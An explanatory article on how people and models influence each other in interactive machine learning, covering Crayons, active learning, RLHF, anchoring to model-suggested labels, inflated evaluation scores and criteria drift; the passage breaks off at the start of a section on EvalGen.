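# Mutual influence between humans and models in interactive machine learning

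## Interactive machine learning and the two directions of influence

In interactive machine learning, a person trains a model by looking at its output after each small update and choosing the next input in response. The model may filter spam, control a robot or turn gestures into sound. The person's inputs change the model, and the model's outputs change what the person does next. Any explanation of the finished model's behavior has to account for both influences.

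*A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) describes Crayons, a simple early example of interactive machine learning built for interface designers who knew nothing about image processing. Suppose a designer wants software that can follow a hand. The designer loads some photographs, defines two "crayons", Skin and Background, and paints a few strokes of each over the first picture. Crayons trains a classifier on the painted pixels and shows its prediction for every pixel as a semi-transparent colour over the image. In the paper's example, the first classifier labels too much of the image as background. The designer paints more skin where it missed the hand, and the second classifier labels most of the hand correctly but also labels some of the background as skin. The designer corrects those patches with more paint, and the next classifier is usable.

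Designers choose where to paint in the second round based on where the first classifier failed. Twenty images of 77,000 pixels each could yield over a million labelled examples, but designers produced around 100,000 because they painted only the pixels that needed correcting. The training set therefore reflects the classifier's mistakes as well as the designer's knowledge of hands.

Fails and Olsen also fitted the algorithm to the person. Their classifier is a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests on pixel colours, and it had to retrain in one to three seconds. To speed it up, they searched for each test's cut-off only among the middle fifth of the values, which made the tree learn somewhat less well. Designers made up for that by correcting faster. Five briefly trained users took 5 minutes 20 seconds on average to reach 98% agreement with a hand-labelled reference on the skin task,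 and 39 seconds for a laser spot. Users who checked often, after painting only a little, finished sooner than those who painted a lot between checks. Five users are too few for statistical significance, as Fails and Olsen acknowledge, but the 98% agreement clearly depended on the users' corrections as well as the tree.

### What makes training interactive

*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) gives the standard definition of interactive machine learning, in which model updates are rapid (the model changes as soon as the user gives input), focused (only one aspect changes) and incremental (the change is small). A user can therefore see what one action did before choosing another.

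In their contrasting case, machine-learning specialists helped biochemists build a taxonomy of proteins. The specialists clustered the protein structures and then met the biochemists, who might object that two proteins belonged apart or that a cluster was too small. The specialists adjusted their parameters, recomputed the clusters and brought the result to the next meeting. Influence ran both ways here too, since the biochemists were objecting to a clustering they had just seen. But they worked with the model through the specialists, and the clustering changed in many ways between meetings. The team found this so laborious that it later wrote algorithms that let a person inspect many clusterings in a single sitting.

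In the lecture slides *Interactive Machine Learning*, Knox adds the condition that the person gives input on purpose, as a teacher. This excludes websites that adapt to visitors' clicks without their knowledge, which Amershi and colleagues also exclude.

The final model need not show that it was trained interactively. Dudley and Kristensson (2018), in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, point out that one could collect all the inputs from a Crayons session, give them to a standard learning method as one batch, and replicate the finished model's behaviour. But the batch method could not supply those inputs itself, because the user produces them in the process of refining the model.

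Painting pixels is only one way to take part in interactive machine learning. Amershi and colleagues, and Dudley and Kristensson, describe several points at which a person acts, and the person gets a different response at each one.

| The person's act | What comes back from the learner | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing examples | Current predictions across the data, errors included | Crayons colours every pixel with its guess |
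| Labelling | A new prediction, or a new order of items to consider | ReGroup, a tool for making contact groups, reorders its suggestions after each pick |
| Assessing quality | A summary of right and wrong predictions | ManiMatrix displays errors by type, and the user can ask for fewer of one type |
| Revising rules | The reasons behind a prediction | A text classifier displays how strongly it ties the word "job" to news, and the user can adjust the tie |
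| Deciding to stop | Accuracy so far, where the interface displays it | Users of one system typically stopped some time after accuracy had peaked |

ReGroup shows how the two directions of influence are entangled. It treats a contact the user skips in the list as an implied "no". The learner orders the list, and that order affects which contacts the user can skip, so the learner partly determines its own negative labels.

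*Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Cui, Koppol and colleagues, 2021) surveys the forms a teacher's input can take, such as demonstrating a task or stating a preference, and treats the choice among them as affecting both the teacher's performance and the resulting data. People don't always use interactive tools interactively. Dudley and Kristensson cite a study in which some participants ran only one or two rounds of training and put their effort into careful labelling instead.

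### The claim that the two influences are hard to separate

Amershi and colleagues conclude from cases like these that rapid, focused and incremental cycles couple user and system tightly, so that each influences the other and "it is difficult to decouple their influence on the resulting model". They later make the stronger claim that it is "impossible to study the system in isolation from the user". The second claim does not follow from the first, and it still leaves room to study user and system together, in experiments that vary one and hold the other fixed. It is a separate question whether such experiments could divide a model's behaviour into a human share and a machine share.

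The evidence consists of case studies, which support the claim of mutual influence better than the claim that the two influences are inseparable. Crayons users changed where they painted. Students using the Wekinator, which trains a neural network to turn gestures into sound, learned to give cleaner examples, and some adjusted their goals to what the learner seemed able to do. A professional cellist who was training it to recognise her gestures found that her bowing was less precise than she had believed. None of these studies measured how much the user and the learner each contributed to the final model.

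The Crayons and Wekinator cases also differ in whether the user's goal changes. A designer using Crayons who paints the edge of a hand because the classifier missed it still has the same idea of skin, whereas a student using Wekinator who settles for a different instrument now wants something new.

### Co-adaptation and its neighbours

Researchers use the term co-adaptation for this two-way process, in which the person and the learner each change in response to the other. The term is older than interactive machine learning. Mackay (1990) used it in *Users and Customizable Software* for phenomena in which an environment and human behaviour affect each other. She studied people who wrote their own rules for sorting email, and the customisation files of 51 staff at a computing project at MIT. She argued that existing research treated either technology as the fixed cause of what people did or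 the organisation as the cause of how it used technology, and that neither approach could explain how people customised their software. The research group ex-situ later described four relations in *Human-computer partnerships*: people adapt to computers, people adapt computers, computers adapt to people, and computers adapt people.

Some notation helps to keep co-adaptation apart from things that resemble it. Let $\theta_t$ be the learner at round $t$, $h_t$ the person's state (their idea of the category, their standards, their goals) and $d_t$ the input the person gives. Then:

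$$d_t = g(h_t, \theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, d_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = k(h_t, \theta_{t+1})$$

Here $g$ is how the person responds to the current learner, $f$ is the training algorithm, and $k$ is how the person changes after seeing the update. In one-way training, somebody labels a dataset and the learner fits it, so $g$ does not depend on $\theta_t$ and $h_t$ stays constant. The Crayons designer's input depends on $\theta_t$, but $h_t$ may hardly change. The Wekinator students' input depended on $\theta_t$, and their $h_t$ changed as well.

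Active learning doesn't fit neatly into either of these. The algorithm selects items, often those whose predictions are least certain, and asks an "oracle", the field's word for whoever answers, to label them. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual assumptions: each item has a single true label, the oracle gives that label without error, and every item is equally hard or costly to label. If the first two hold, the algorithm affects which items are labelled but not which labels they receive.

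Real labellers make mistakes and leave some items unlabelled. Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, paid online workers to label 3,000 texts from each of three collections. Average accuracy was 74% on news topics, 79% on consumer complaints and 56.5% on film genres, and workers left between 3% and 8% of the texts unlabelled. But the workers finished before any algorithm requested a label, and the algorithms then looked up the stored answers. The experiment therefore includes human error but not co-adaptation. Co-adaptation requires the learner to be present, as it was when Cakmak and colleagues had people teach a robot that constantly asked questions. Some participants reported beginning to "lose track of what they were teaching".

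People can also mistake concept drift, a change in the world's data, for co-adaptation. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines it as a change over time in the joint distribution $p_t(X, y)$ of inputs and correct outputs. Spammers who switch from pills to cryptocurrency cause drift, regardless of who labels the mail. If a labeller decides halfway through that newsletters count as spam, $h_t$ changes while the mail stays the same. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) calls this concept evolution. It becomes part of co-adaptation if the learner's output prompted the change, as in criteria drift, where grading a model's outputs alters the grader's standards. These cases are hard to tell apart from the stored labels alone, because in each one similar messages start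 to receive different labels.

*Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2025) found that published work uses "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably. About 6% of the papers it reviewed described adaptation on one side only, but the review had searched for those two terms, so a high proportion of two-way studies is to be expected. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) covered research on people working with AI more broadly. Of its 50 works, 7 had mutual adaptation, 20 had adaptation in one direction and 23 had none. Only 11 followed anyone beyond a single episode, which is limited evidence about a process that takes repeated rounds.

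### Language models and human feedback

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, treating the piece the writer actually used as the correct one. To produce an answer, a program picks the next piece according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The model is therefore a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next piece. After this first training, the model may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it, so developers train it further.

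Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a common form of that further training. People see two outputs for the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, which assigns a score $r(x, y)$ to each output $y$ for a prompt $x$. In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers output $a$ to output $b$ is $\sigma(r(x,a) - r(x,b))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This probability is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 0 or 1 as the gap between them widens. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its outputs score highly, usually with a penalty for moving far from the model they started with. The reward model stands in for the raters because people could not judge every output that the training requires.

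RLHF is barely interactive by the definition of Amershi and colleagues, because raters may judge many thousands of outputs before the model changes, and a rater seldom learns how any one judgement affected it. It has more in common with the protein meetings than with Crayons. Influence can still run in both directions, because raters judge outputs that a model produced, their judgements shape the next model, and raters may then judge that model's outputs. The equations above include only one person, whereas RLHF has many raters, who may disagree with each other and may not be the same people from one round to the next.

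### The objection to "human in the loop"

People often describe all of these arrangements as having a "human in the loop". In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object that the phrase usually doesn't describe a loop. It comes from control engineering, where sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine. When a deployed system recommends a decision to an official, information arrives from many places, but the outcome does not routinely flow back to them. The phrase still reassures readers, and Wilson and colleagues argue that European law has given organisations a reason to use it, since some protections apply only to decisions made solely by machine.

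They make an exception for interactive machine learning, where feedback does return to the learner and change it, but they add that "learning loops are not designed to provide oversight". Learning loops and oversight are easily confused. For example, *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of human-AI collaboration, describes the feedback cycle that improves a model as human oversight that helps to reduce bias. The objection applies especially to co-adaptation, because an overseer needs a standard that the system being inspected has not shaped. A teacher whose idea of the category has changed in response to the learner's outputs may no longer have one.

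Wilson and colleagues are less convincing when they write that interactive learning systems are nowhere near use in consequential settings. That is a fair description of Crayons, but companies have long applied RLHF to chatbots that people consult about their health. The exception doesn't undermine their practical advice, which is that a reader who meets the phrase should ask whether the human acts during training or during decisions and, if during decisions, what evidence there is that the human's presence has any effect.

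## How the examples and suggested labels a model shows affect human labels

Before a person has labelled anything, a model can influence their labels by choosing which items they see, so that the judgements available for training include many for some parts of the data and none for others. The model can also suggest a label for each item, which the person then accepts or changes, and this suggestion can change the person's judgement.

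### Selecting the items people judge

Uncertainty sampling is the active-learning rule of asking about the least certain predictions. Suppose a spam filter gives five emails these probabilities of being spam: 0.97, 0.81, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.04. With two categories, the least certain prediction is the one nearest 0.5, so the filter requests a label for the third email. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

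$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 0.99 bits for the third email and 0.19 bits for the first. A label for the third email settles a nearly 50-50 prediction, while a label for the first would probably confirm what the model already predicts.

Uncertainty sampling can make the labelled data unrepresentative even when every label is correct. Suppose 200 of 1,000 emails are spam and a person has time to label 100. If the filter's probabilities are accurate and it selects 100 emails whose probability of being spam is close to 0.5, about half of those will be spam. An estimate of the share of spam based on the labelled emails would then be about 50% instead of 20%. The same 100 labels may still train a better filter than 100 random ones would, which is why people use the method.

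The rule may also affect how reliably people answer. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, expect people to be unsure about items near the boundary between two categories, and they found that people's scores for words and images rose roughly in line with distance from a fitted boundary. In their model, a person answers "yes" with probability $\sigma(ws)$, where $s$ is the item's signed distance from the person's own boundary (positive on the "yes" side), $\sigma$ is the same function as in the reward model, and $w$ sets how sharply the person distinguishes the categories. At the boundary, the person answers "yes" half the time. Early in training, the learner's boundary may be far from the person's, and the items it selects may be easy to label. As the two boundaries come together, the person is unsure about more of the selected items, so a learner that is doing well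 tends to collect labels that are increasingly close to guesses.

A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, so Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also tried asking people to pick the most positive (or most negative) of four words and label it, or to rank all four. In simulations built from crowdsourced judgements, a learner needed 1,310 yes-or-no labels to reach 75% accuracy, compared with 468 picks or 191 rankings. People took about 4.4 seconds for a label, 6.5 for a pick and 17.3 for a ranking. At those speeds, reaching 75% accuracy would take roughly 95 minutes of labelling, 51 minutes of picking or 55 minutes of ranking.

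These questions give the learner another way to influence the answer, because the chance of picking an item depends on what else is on the screen. In the model, the probability of choosing item $i$ from a set $S$ is

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{e^{ks_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{ks_j}}$$

where $k$ sets how consistently people choose the highest-scoring item. Take a mildly positive word with $ks = 1$. Beside three neutral words ($ks = 0$), people pick it 48% of the time. If a strongly positive word ($ks = 2$) replaces one of the neutral ones, the figure falls to 22%, although nobody has changed their opinion of the first word. A learning algorithm can allow for this as long as it keeps a record of the whole set.

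### Which predictions to display

In many interactive systems, people choose their own examples, but only from what the interface displays. In *CueFlik*, Fogarty, Tan and colleagues (2008) tested how much the display matters, using a program of the same name that sorts web image search results. A user who wants product photographs drags some images into a "match" group and others into a "reject" group, and the program ranks every image by its distance from the nearest example in each group.

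Twelve people built rules with six versions of the interface, three that showed the whole ranking and three that showed only the 50 best and 50 worst matches. Each person had a printed sheet of ten target images, which the program kept out of the search results. The study measured a rule's quality by how far it raised those targets in the ranking. People who saw only the best and worst matches made better rules, with fewer examples and in less time.

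Fogarty and colleagues suggest that the full ranking drew people's attention to the images in the middle, where the rule was least certain. People found small inconsistencies there and kept adding examples to fix them. Those later examples may have been poor, since images that are hard to rank are often unusual in some way, and the program may have learned irrelevant features from them. This explanation gives a reason to doubt uncertainty sampling, which selects exactly such images. Four of the six versions of CueFlik showed images selected by uncertainty sampling, either in a separate pane or scattered among the results. These images made no significant difference to the quality of the rules.

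The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not rule out others. People using the shorter display might have done better because they stopped sooner or because they chose different images. The effect on quality was also only just significant ($p \approx 0.044$), and the group was small. A follow-up, *Overview-Based Example Selection in End-User Interactive Concept Learning* (Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues, 2009), supports the broader point that the display matters. People trained better models with displays that summarised the model's quality and offered informative examples to choose from than with displays of the best and worst matches.

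### When the learner asks all the questions

In full active learning, the person chooses none of the examples. *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010) compared three ways for a robot to question its teacher: on every turn, only under certain conditions, or only when the teacher invited a question. The conditions depended on how good the teacher's own examples had been and how likely the teacher was to give a useful one by chance.

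The robot learned faster when it asked questions constantly than when the teacher chose examples unaided. But people found the constant questions annoying and one-sided, and some said they had begun to "turn their brain off". According to Amershi and colleagues, the robot learned just as fast in two arrangements where it asked less often, and people preferred both to constant questions or no questions. Of the two, people preferred the one where they invited the questions, because they liked being in control.

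So the extra questions added no speed here, and people lost track of what the robot had learned. Counting labels would not reveal this problem, because someone who has lost track can still answer "yes" or "no" correctly. But they would struggle to notice that the robot has never been given an important kind of example. The evidence that people lost track is their own reports. Asking them to predict what the robot would do next would have been a stronger test.

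### Writing examples to defeat a model

Model errors can also determine which examples people write. In adversarial data collection, people try to write examples that a current model gets wrong, and only the successful ones go into the dataset. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) was an early large study of this method. It used three now-outdated models that answered questions about a passage by selecting a phrase from it: BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, from weakest to strongest.

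A paid writer read a passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer. The model then gave its own answer, and the program compared the two with a score called F1. F1 combines precision, which here is the share of the model's words that are in the human answer, and recall, the share of the human's words that are in the model's answer:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

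Bartolo and colleagues had people write questions to beat one of three models, and collected 12,000 questions against each, 36,000 in all. The writer highlighted the correct answer, and F1 measured its word overlap with the model's answer. If F1 was above 0.4, the model won and the writer had to try again. For example, if the writer highlighted "New York" and the model answered "New York City", precision was 2/3, recall was 1 and F1 was 0.8. Writers beat BiDAF on 59% of attempts, BERT on 47% and RoBERTa on 44%.

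Questions differed more from ordinary ones when the model was stronger. In SQuAD, a standard set of questions that people wrote without a model, the longest run of words shared by question and passage averaged 3.0 words, compared with 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0 in the three new sets. Some of this drop may come from the instructions, which told writers to avoid words from the passage. The new questions also involved more paraphrase, comparison and reasoning in several steps. Questions written against stronger models were also harder for people. Other workers' F1 against the original answers was 78.5 out of 100 on the BiDAF set and 73.7 on the RoBERTa set.

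Training only on questions written to defeat a model lowered RoBERTa's score on ordinary questions. RoBERTa scored 82.8 on a test of ordinary questions after training on 10,000 ordinary questions. It scored 80.0 on the same test after training on 10,000 questions written to defeat BiDAF, and 72.1 after training on 10,000 written to defeat RoBERTa itself. Adding the adversarial questions to the full set of ordinary ones removed the loss, so the loss came from the narrow selection of questions rather than from poor labels.

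Some of the questions were hard only for the model produced by a particular training run. BERT's set contained only questions it had failed to answer exactly right, but when Bartolo and colleagues retrained it on the same data with a different random starting point, it got 19 to 20% of them right. Questions that are hard for one model can also be easier for later models. With suitable training, RoBERTa scored 73.2 on the questions BiDAF had failed, not far below the human score of 78.5, though a dataset written against one model can still help to train another.

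The models stayed fixed while people wrote the questions, so the influence ran only from model to writer. It becomes mutual when developers train a new model on those questions and use it to collect the next set.

### Suggested labels

Many labelling projects now show people a model's answer and ask them to review it. The people who run these projects hope that reviewing will be faster than labelling from scratch and that reviewers will catch the model's errors. But seeing the model's answer first may pull reviewers' judgements towards it, an effect called anchoring.

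Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how suggested labels affect human labels in an experiment with 410 paid labellers and over 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Labellers could apply any number of 20 labels from a codebook to each quote, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" and "Getting back to normal". The control group saw no suggestions. A second group saw labels proposed by the language model GPT-4, listed under the quote as "Suggested tags". A third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and a fourth saw the suggested labels already highlighted in the form. Five people labelled each quote in each condition. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the plain list with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, and again with 200 quotes from conversations in Boston.

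Labellers took longer when they saw suggestions, although the researchers had predicted that suggestions would save time. They averaged 54 seconds per quote without suggestions, 66 with highlighted labels, 78 or 79 with a list from GPT-4 and 91 with a list from Llama. Those who saw suggestions also had to rate them, which may account for some of the difference. They reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task. On check questions with widely agreed answers, about 12% of answers were wrong overall, with no significant difference between conditions, so these results don't show whether the extra confidence was justified.

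The labels changed a lot. Schroeder and colleagues counted how many of the model's suggested labels the human group also chose, requiring three, four or all five people to agree.

| Labellers who had to agree | No suggestions (compared with GPT-4's labels) | GPT-4 suggestions, across three displays | Llama suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
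| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

Highlighting produced the most unanimous agreement, at 38%. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not notably change how helpful they found the suggestions.

Such changes can alter the conclusions of research that uses the labels. In the control group, "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for vaccination, with 4 quotes. In the group that had seen GPT-4's list, it had 19 quotes and tied for second most common. A health department studying what had persuaded people would have drawn different lessons from the same conversations.

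### How influenced labels inflate a model's score

Developers often test a model against human labels. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the majority vote of people who had seen no suggestions, and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Llama's average F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison, although neither model had changed. The largest rises were on labels where people and the model had disagreed most, including one on trust in community organisations, where F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

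Suppose a model judges whether each of ten quotes expresses mistrust, and it answers "yes" for quotes 3 through 7. Its precision is the share of those "yes" answers that match the human standard, and its recall is the share of the standard's "yes" answers that the model also gave.

| Human standard | Quotes labelled "yes" | Precision | Recall | Model's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who saw no suggestions | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2/5 | 2/4 | 0.44 |
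| People who saw the model's answers | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0.80 |

Three of the ten human labels differ between the rows. People who saw the suggestions added quotes 5 and 6 and left out quote 2, and the model's score nearly doubled. The reason is clear from another way of writing the formula:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of "yes" answers that the model and people both gave, $FP$ the number that only the model gave, and $FN$ the number that only people gave. When people accept a suggestion they would otherwise have rejected, an item moves from $FP$ to $TP$. When they leave out a label because the model did not suggest it, $FN$ falls by one. Both changes raise the score.

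The example does not show which set of human labels is better. If quotes 5 and 6 do express mistrust and quote 2 does not, the labellers who saw suggestions were right and 0.80 is the fairer score. But the model's score would have risen about as much if it had suggested wrong labels and people had accepted them, so a high score against labels that the model influenced is weak evidence that the model is good. A developer can avoid this problem by having people label some items without suggestions and testing the model only on those.

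Five people who have all seen the same suggested label will agree partly because they saw it. Their agreement is therefore misleading as a sign of label quality, though researchers often treat it as one.

### Whether suggestions remove disagreement

More agreement could also mean that people have stopped differing over trivial details. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, tried to tell these possibilities apart by having eighteen university volunteers label surveillance videos. The volunteers marked where each event began and ended, named it, and classed it as normal or abnormal. Each labelled five videos with a model's suggestions and five without, for 180 sessions in all.

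Here suggestions did save time, cutting the average session by 23%, from 190 to 146 seconds. The result probably differs from that for the New York quotes because drawing segments on a timeline takes much longer than ticking boxes. People who had seen suggestions agreed with each other more (0.67 against 0.62 on a measure that corrects for chance). They chose more similar start and end times, while the variety of their labels, measured by entropy, hardly changed (1.17 against 1.18). Gutiérrez and colleagues conclude, cautiously, that the suggestions mainly gave people an editable starting point for timing and did not greatly reduce the variety of interpretations.

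The entropy result is weaker support for this than it seems, because entropy was calculated from everyone's pooled labels for a video. Suppose one person labels the two parts of a video "fight" then "play", and another labels them "play" then "fight". Half of the pooled labels are "fight", so the entropy is 1 bit. If a suggestion then persuades both people to answer "fight" then "play", they now agree, but the entropy is still 1 bit. Tighter timing can't easily explain the rise in agreement either, because agreement was measured over 25-second blocks and people typically moved the suggested boundaries by little more than a second. Some of the rise may therefore have come from people choosing the same labels.

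According to the record of edits, people left only 24% of suggested segments unchanged and relabelled half of them, so they were not simply approving what they saw. But nobody deleted a suggested segment, even though people moved, renamed or merged some of them. Gutiérrez and colleagues accept that people can edit heavily while still working within a structure that the model supplied.

### When moving toward the model is a mistake

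When a task has a checkable answer, there is evidence that a model's suggestions can help people replace wrong labels with right ones. Amershi and colleagues describe two studies by Rosenthal and Dey (2010), who varied the information people saw when a model asked them for a label. In one study, people sorted strangers' emails and judged whether strangers could be interrupted. In the other, they labelled sensor recordings of their own physical activity. In both studies, people were most accurate when they saw enough context about the item and the model's prediction, but not how uncertain the prediction was. The context may have helped people judge the prediction as well as the item, so the studies do not show that a suggestion without context would work as well.

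It also complicates combining suggestions with uncertainty sampling. In the spam example, the filter would select the email with a probability of 0.55 for labeling and suggest "spam", which is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The person may also be unsure about that email and so have little basis for rejecting the suggestion. Schroeder and colleagues propose displaying the model's confidence to reduce the suggestion's influence, whereas Rosenthal and Dey's participants did best when confidence was not shown. The two recommendations may suit different tasks, and neither study shows which to follow when the model is least certain.

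Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied how people check suggestions when there is a right answer. Their 2,784 participants read tables from company reports and decided whether a greenhouse gas emissions figure, given "according to the AI", was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. Each person saw ten tables. The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong, and the researchers scored people on the other seven, of which four were wrong.

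Half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This extra work made them reject fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. That gain disappeared in a statistical model that allowed for participants' characteristics. Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants nor the quality of the first three suggestions made a clear difference. To keep effort from affecting the decision, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones.

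About half of the participants had answered questions on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. Researchers cannot assign attitudes at random, so other differences between people may explain part of these results.

How far these results apply elsewhere depends on how often the suggestions are right. Let $c$ be the share of suggestions that are correct, $o$ the share of correct ones a person wrongly rejects, and $u$ the share of wrong ones the person accepts. Then:

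$$\text{accuracy} = c(1-o) + (1-c)(1-u)$$

In the seven scored tables, the share of correct suggestions, $c$, was 3/7, so a person who rejected everything would have scored 57%. A sceptic who rejected 30% of correct suggestions ($o = 0.30$) and accepted 25% of wrong ones ($u = 0.25$) would have scored 73%, and a more trusting person with $o = 0.20$ and $u = 0.40$ would have scored 69%. If 90% of suggestions were correct, the sceptic would score 70.5% and the trusting person 78%. The advantage of scepticism in the experiment may therefore reflect the high rate of wrong suggestions. The extra work of correcting would also look better with a good model, because wrongly rejected suggestions would then matter more than wrongly accepted ones.

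Whether participants caught an error also depended on its kind. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Review is weakest when the reviewer lacks the understanding needed to spot the error. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they could measure how well people reviewed but not whether people would have done better or worse without the suggestions.

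Subjective tasks are harder to assess because they have no agreed answers to judge changes in labels against. The unassisted labels in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment are not a reliable standard either. Labellers had a list of 20 labels and took under a minute per quote, and agreement in a preliminary exercise was low to medium. Accepting a suggestion could have been a correction if it reminded someone of a label they had overlooked. But for "Health Education & Support", GPT-4's F1 against the unassisted group was only 0.20, and Schroeder and colleagues suggest that the model may have applied a different definition of the category. Its F1 against people who saw its suggestions was 0.76. If the definition was different, the assisted and unassisted labels measured different things under the same name.

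GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other at only 0.62, yet each model scored 0.79 against the people who had seen its suggestions. Each group may have been drawn toward the model it saw. Alternatively, if the two models made different mistakes, both groups may have found the same good set of labels. Comparing the groups' labels would help to decide between these explanations. If people used the suggestions to find labels they had overlooked, the two groups should have given similar answers, including on quotes where the models differed. If each group followed its own model on those quotes, the labels came more from the suggestions than from the quotes. Participants could also be tested on new quotes without suggestions, although those who still agreed with the model might have learned the codebook or kept the model's bias.

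## How people's criteria change as they label and grade

People can change how they label without seeing any suggestion from a model. Suppose someone is sorting web pages by whether they are about travel. A hotel guide is easy to place, but a news report about an airline strike and a shop selling suitcases, which come up later, are harder. Deciding where these belong gives the labeller a more exact idea of "travel", but their earlier labels still follow the earlier idea. This is an example of concept evolution, which Kulesza and colleagues warned can make labels inconsistent and so harm the model that learns from them.

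One of five experiments on concept evolution and tools for coping with it tested how common it is. Nine machine-learning experts labeled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) reports that the experts gave a page the same label both times in 81.7% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The average expert therefore changed about 37 labels. A model that reproduced one session's labels perfectly would score only about 82% against the other session's.

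Some of those changes could be slips or coin-flips on hard pages. To check, the researchers used a test of symmetry. If $b$ pages went from "yes" to "no" and $c$ went from "no" to "yes", the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Someone who has a fixed idea of the category but wavers on some pages should change about as many labels in one direction as in the other. The test statistic must exceed 3.84 for a difference to be significant at the 5% level. If 37 changes split 20 to 17, the statistic is 0.24, and if they split 26 to 11, it is 6.1. Six of the nine experts changed significantly more labels in one direction than in the other, so for most of them the category seems to have become broader or narrower.

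The test misses anyone who added some pages to the category and removed an equal number, so six may be an undercount. But people can forget a rule in four weeks, so a lopsided change doesn't prove that the labelling caused it. The experts were also judging web pages rather than a model's outputs, so no learner had changed their idea of the category.

### Grouping, deferring and revising

An ordinary labelling tool has people sort items into two categories, such as "cat" and "not cat". Kulesza and colleagues' alternative, structured labelling, also lets people group items within each category and give each group a short tag. For example, a labeller who is unsure whether a picture of a cat poster counts as a cat can put it in the likelier category, in a group tagged "cat poster", and decide after seeing more posters. If they later decide that posters don't count, they can move the whole group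 to "not cat", which relabels every item in it at once. They can also merge or split groups, and the tags help them remember their earlier decisions.

In an assisted version, the tool also recommends a group for each new item and displays similar items. The patent *Structured labeling to facilitate concept evolution in machine learning* gives several ways to compute similarity. One common way is to turn each page into a list of word weights, with high weights for words that are frequent on that page and rare on others, and compare two lists $a$ and $b$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

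$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

This is 1 when two pages use the same weighted words in the same proportions and 0 when they share none.

According to Amershi, people with structured labelling revised their labels significantly more often than people with the ordinary tool, labelled more consistently, and preferred it. The higher consistency suggests that they were revising old labels to fit a newer idea, rather than out of confusion. In the assisted version, people may also have been more consistent because they accepted the groups the tool recommended. That would be anchoring again, but to a suggested group instead of a suggested label. Consistent labelling also doesn't guarantee that the category will be useful to the labeller.

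*Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) extended the idea to crowds of paid workers. Someone who commissions labels usually has to write guidelines before knowing what the difficult cases are. Revolt uses disagreements among the workers to find ambiguous items, and the workers group related items so that the commissioner can decide on the labels afterwards. This costs more at the start, but if the commissioner later changes the category's boundary, they can reuse the groups instead of collecting new data.

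### How EvalGen turns grades into checks

When people grade a model's outputs, the model produces the examples that their criteria must cover. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) described what they called criteria drift: people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading helps them define the criteria, so the criteria change as they grade. They observed this while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs.

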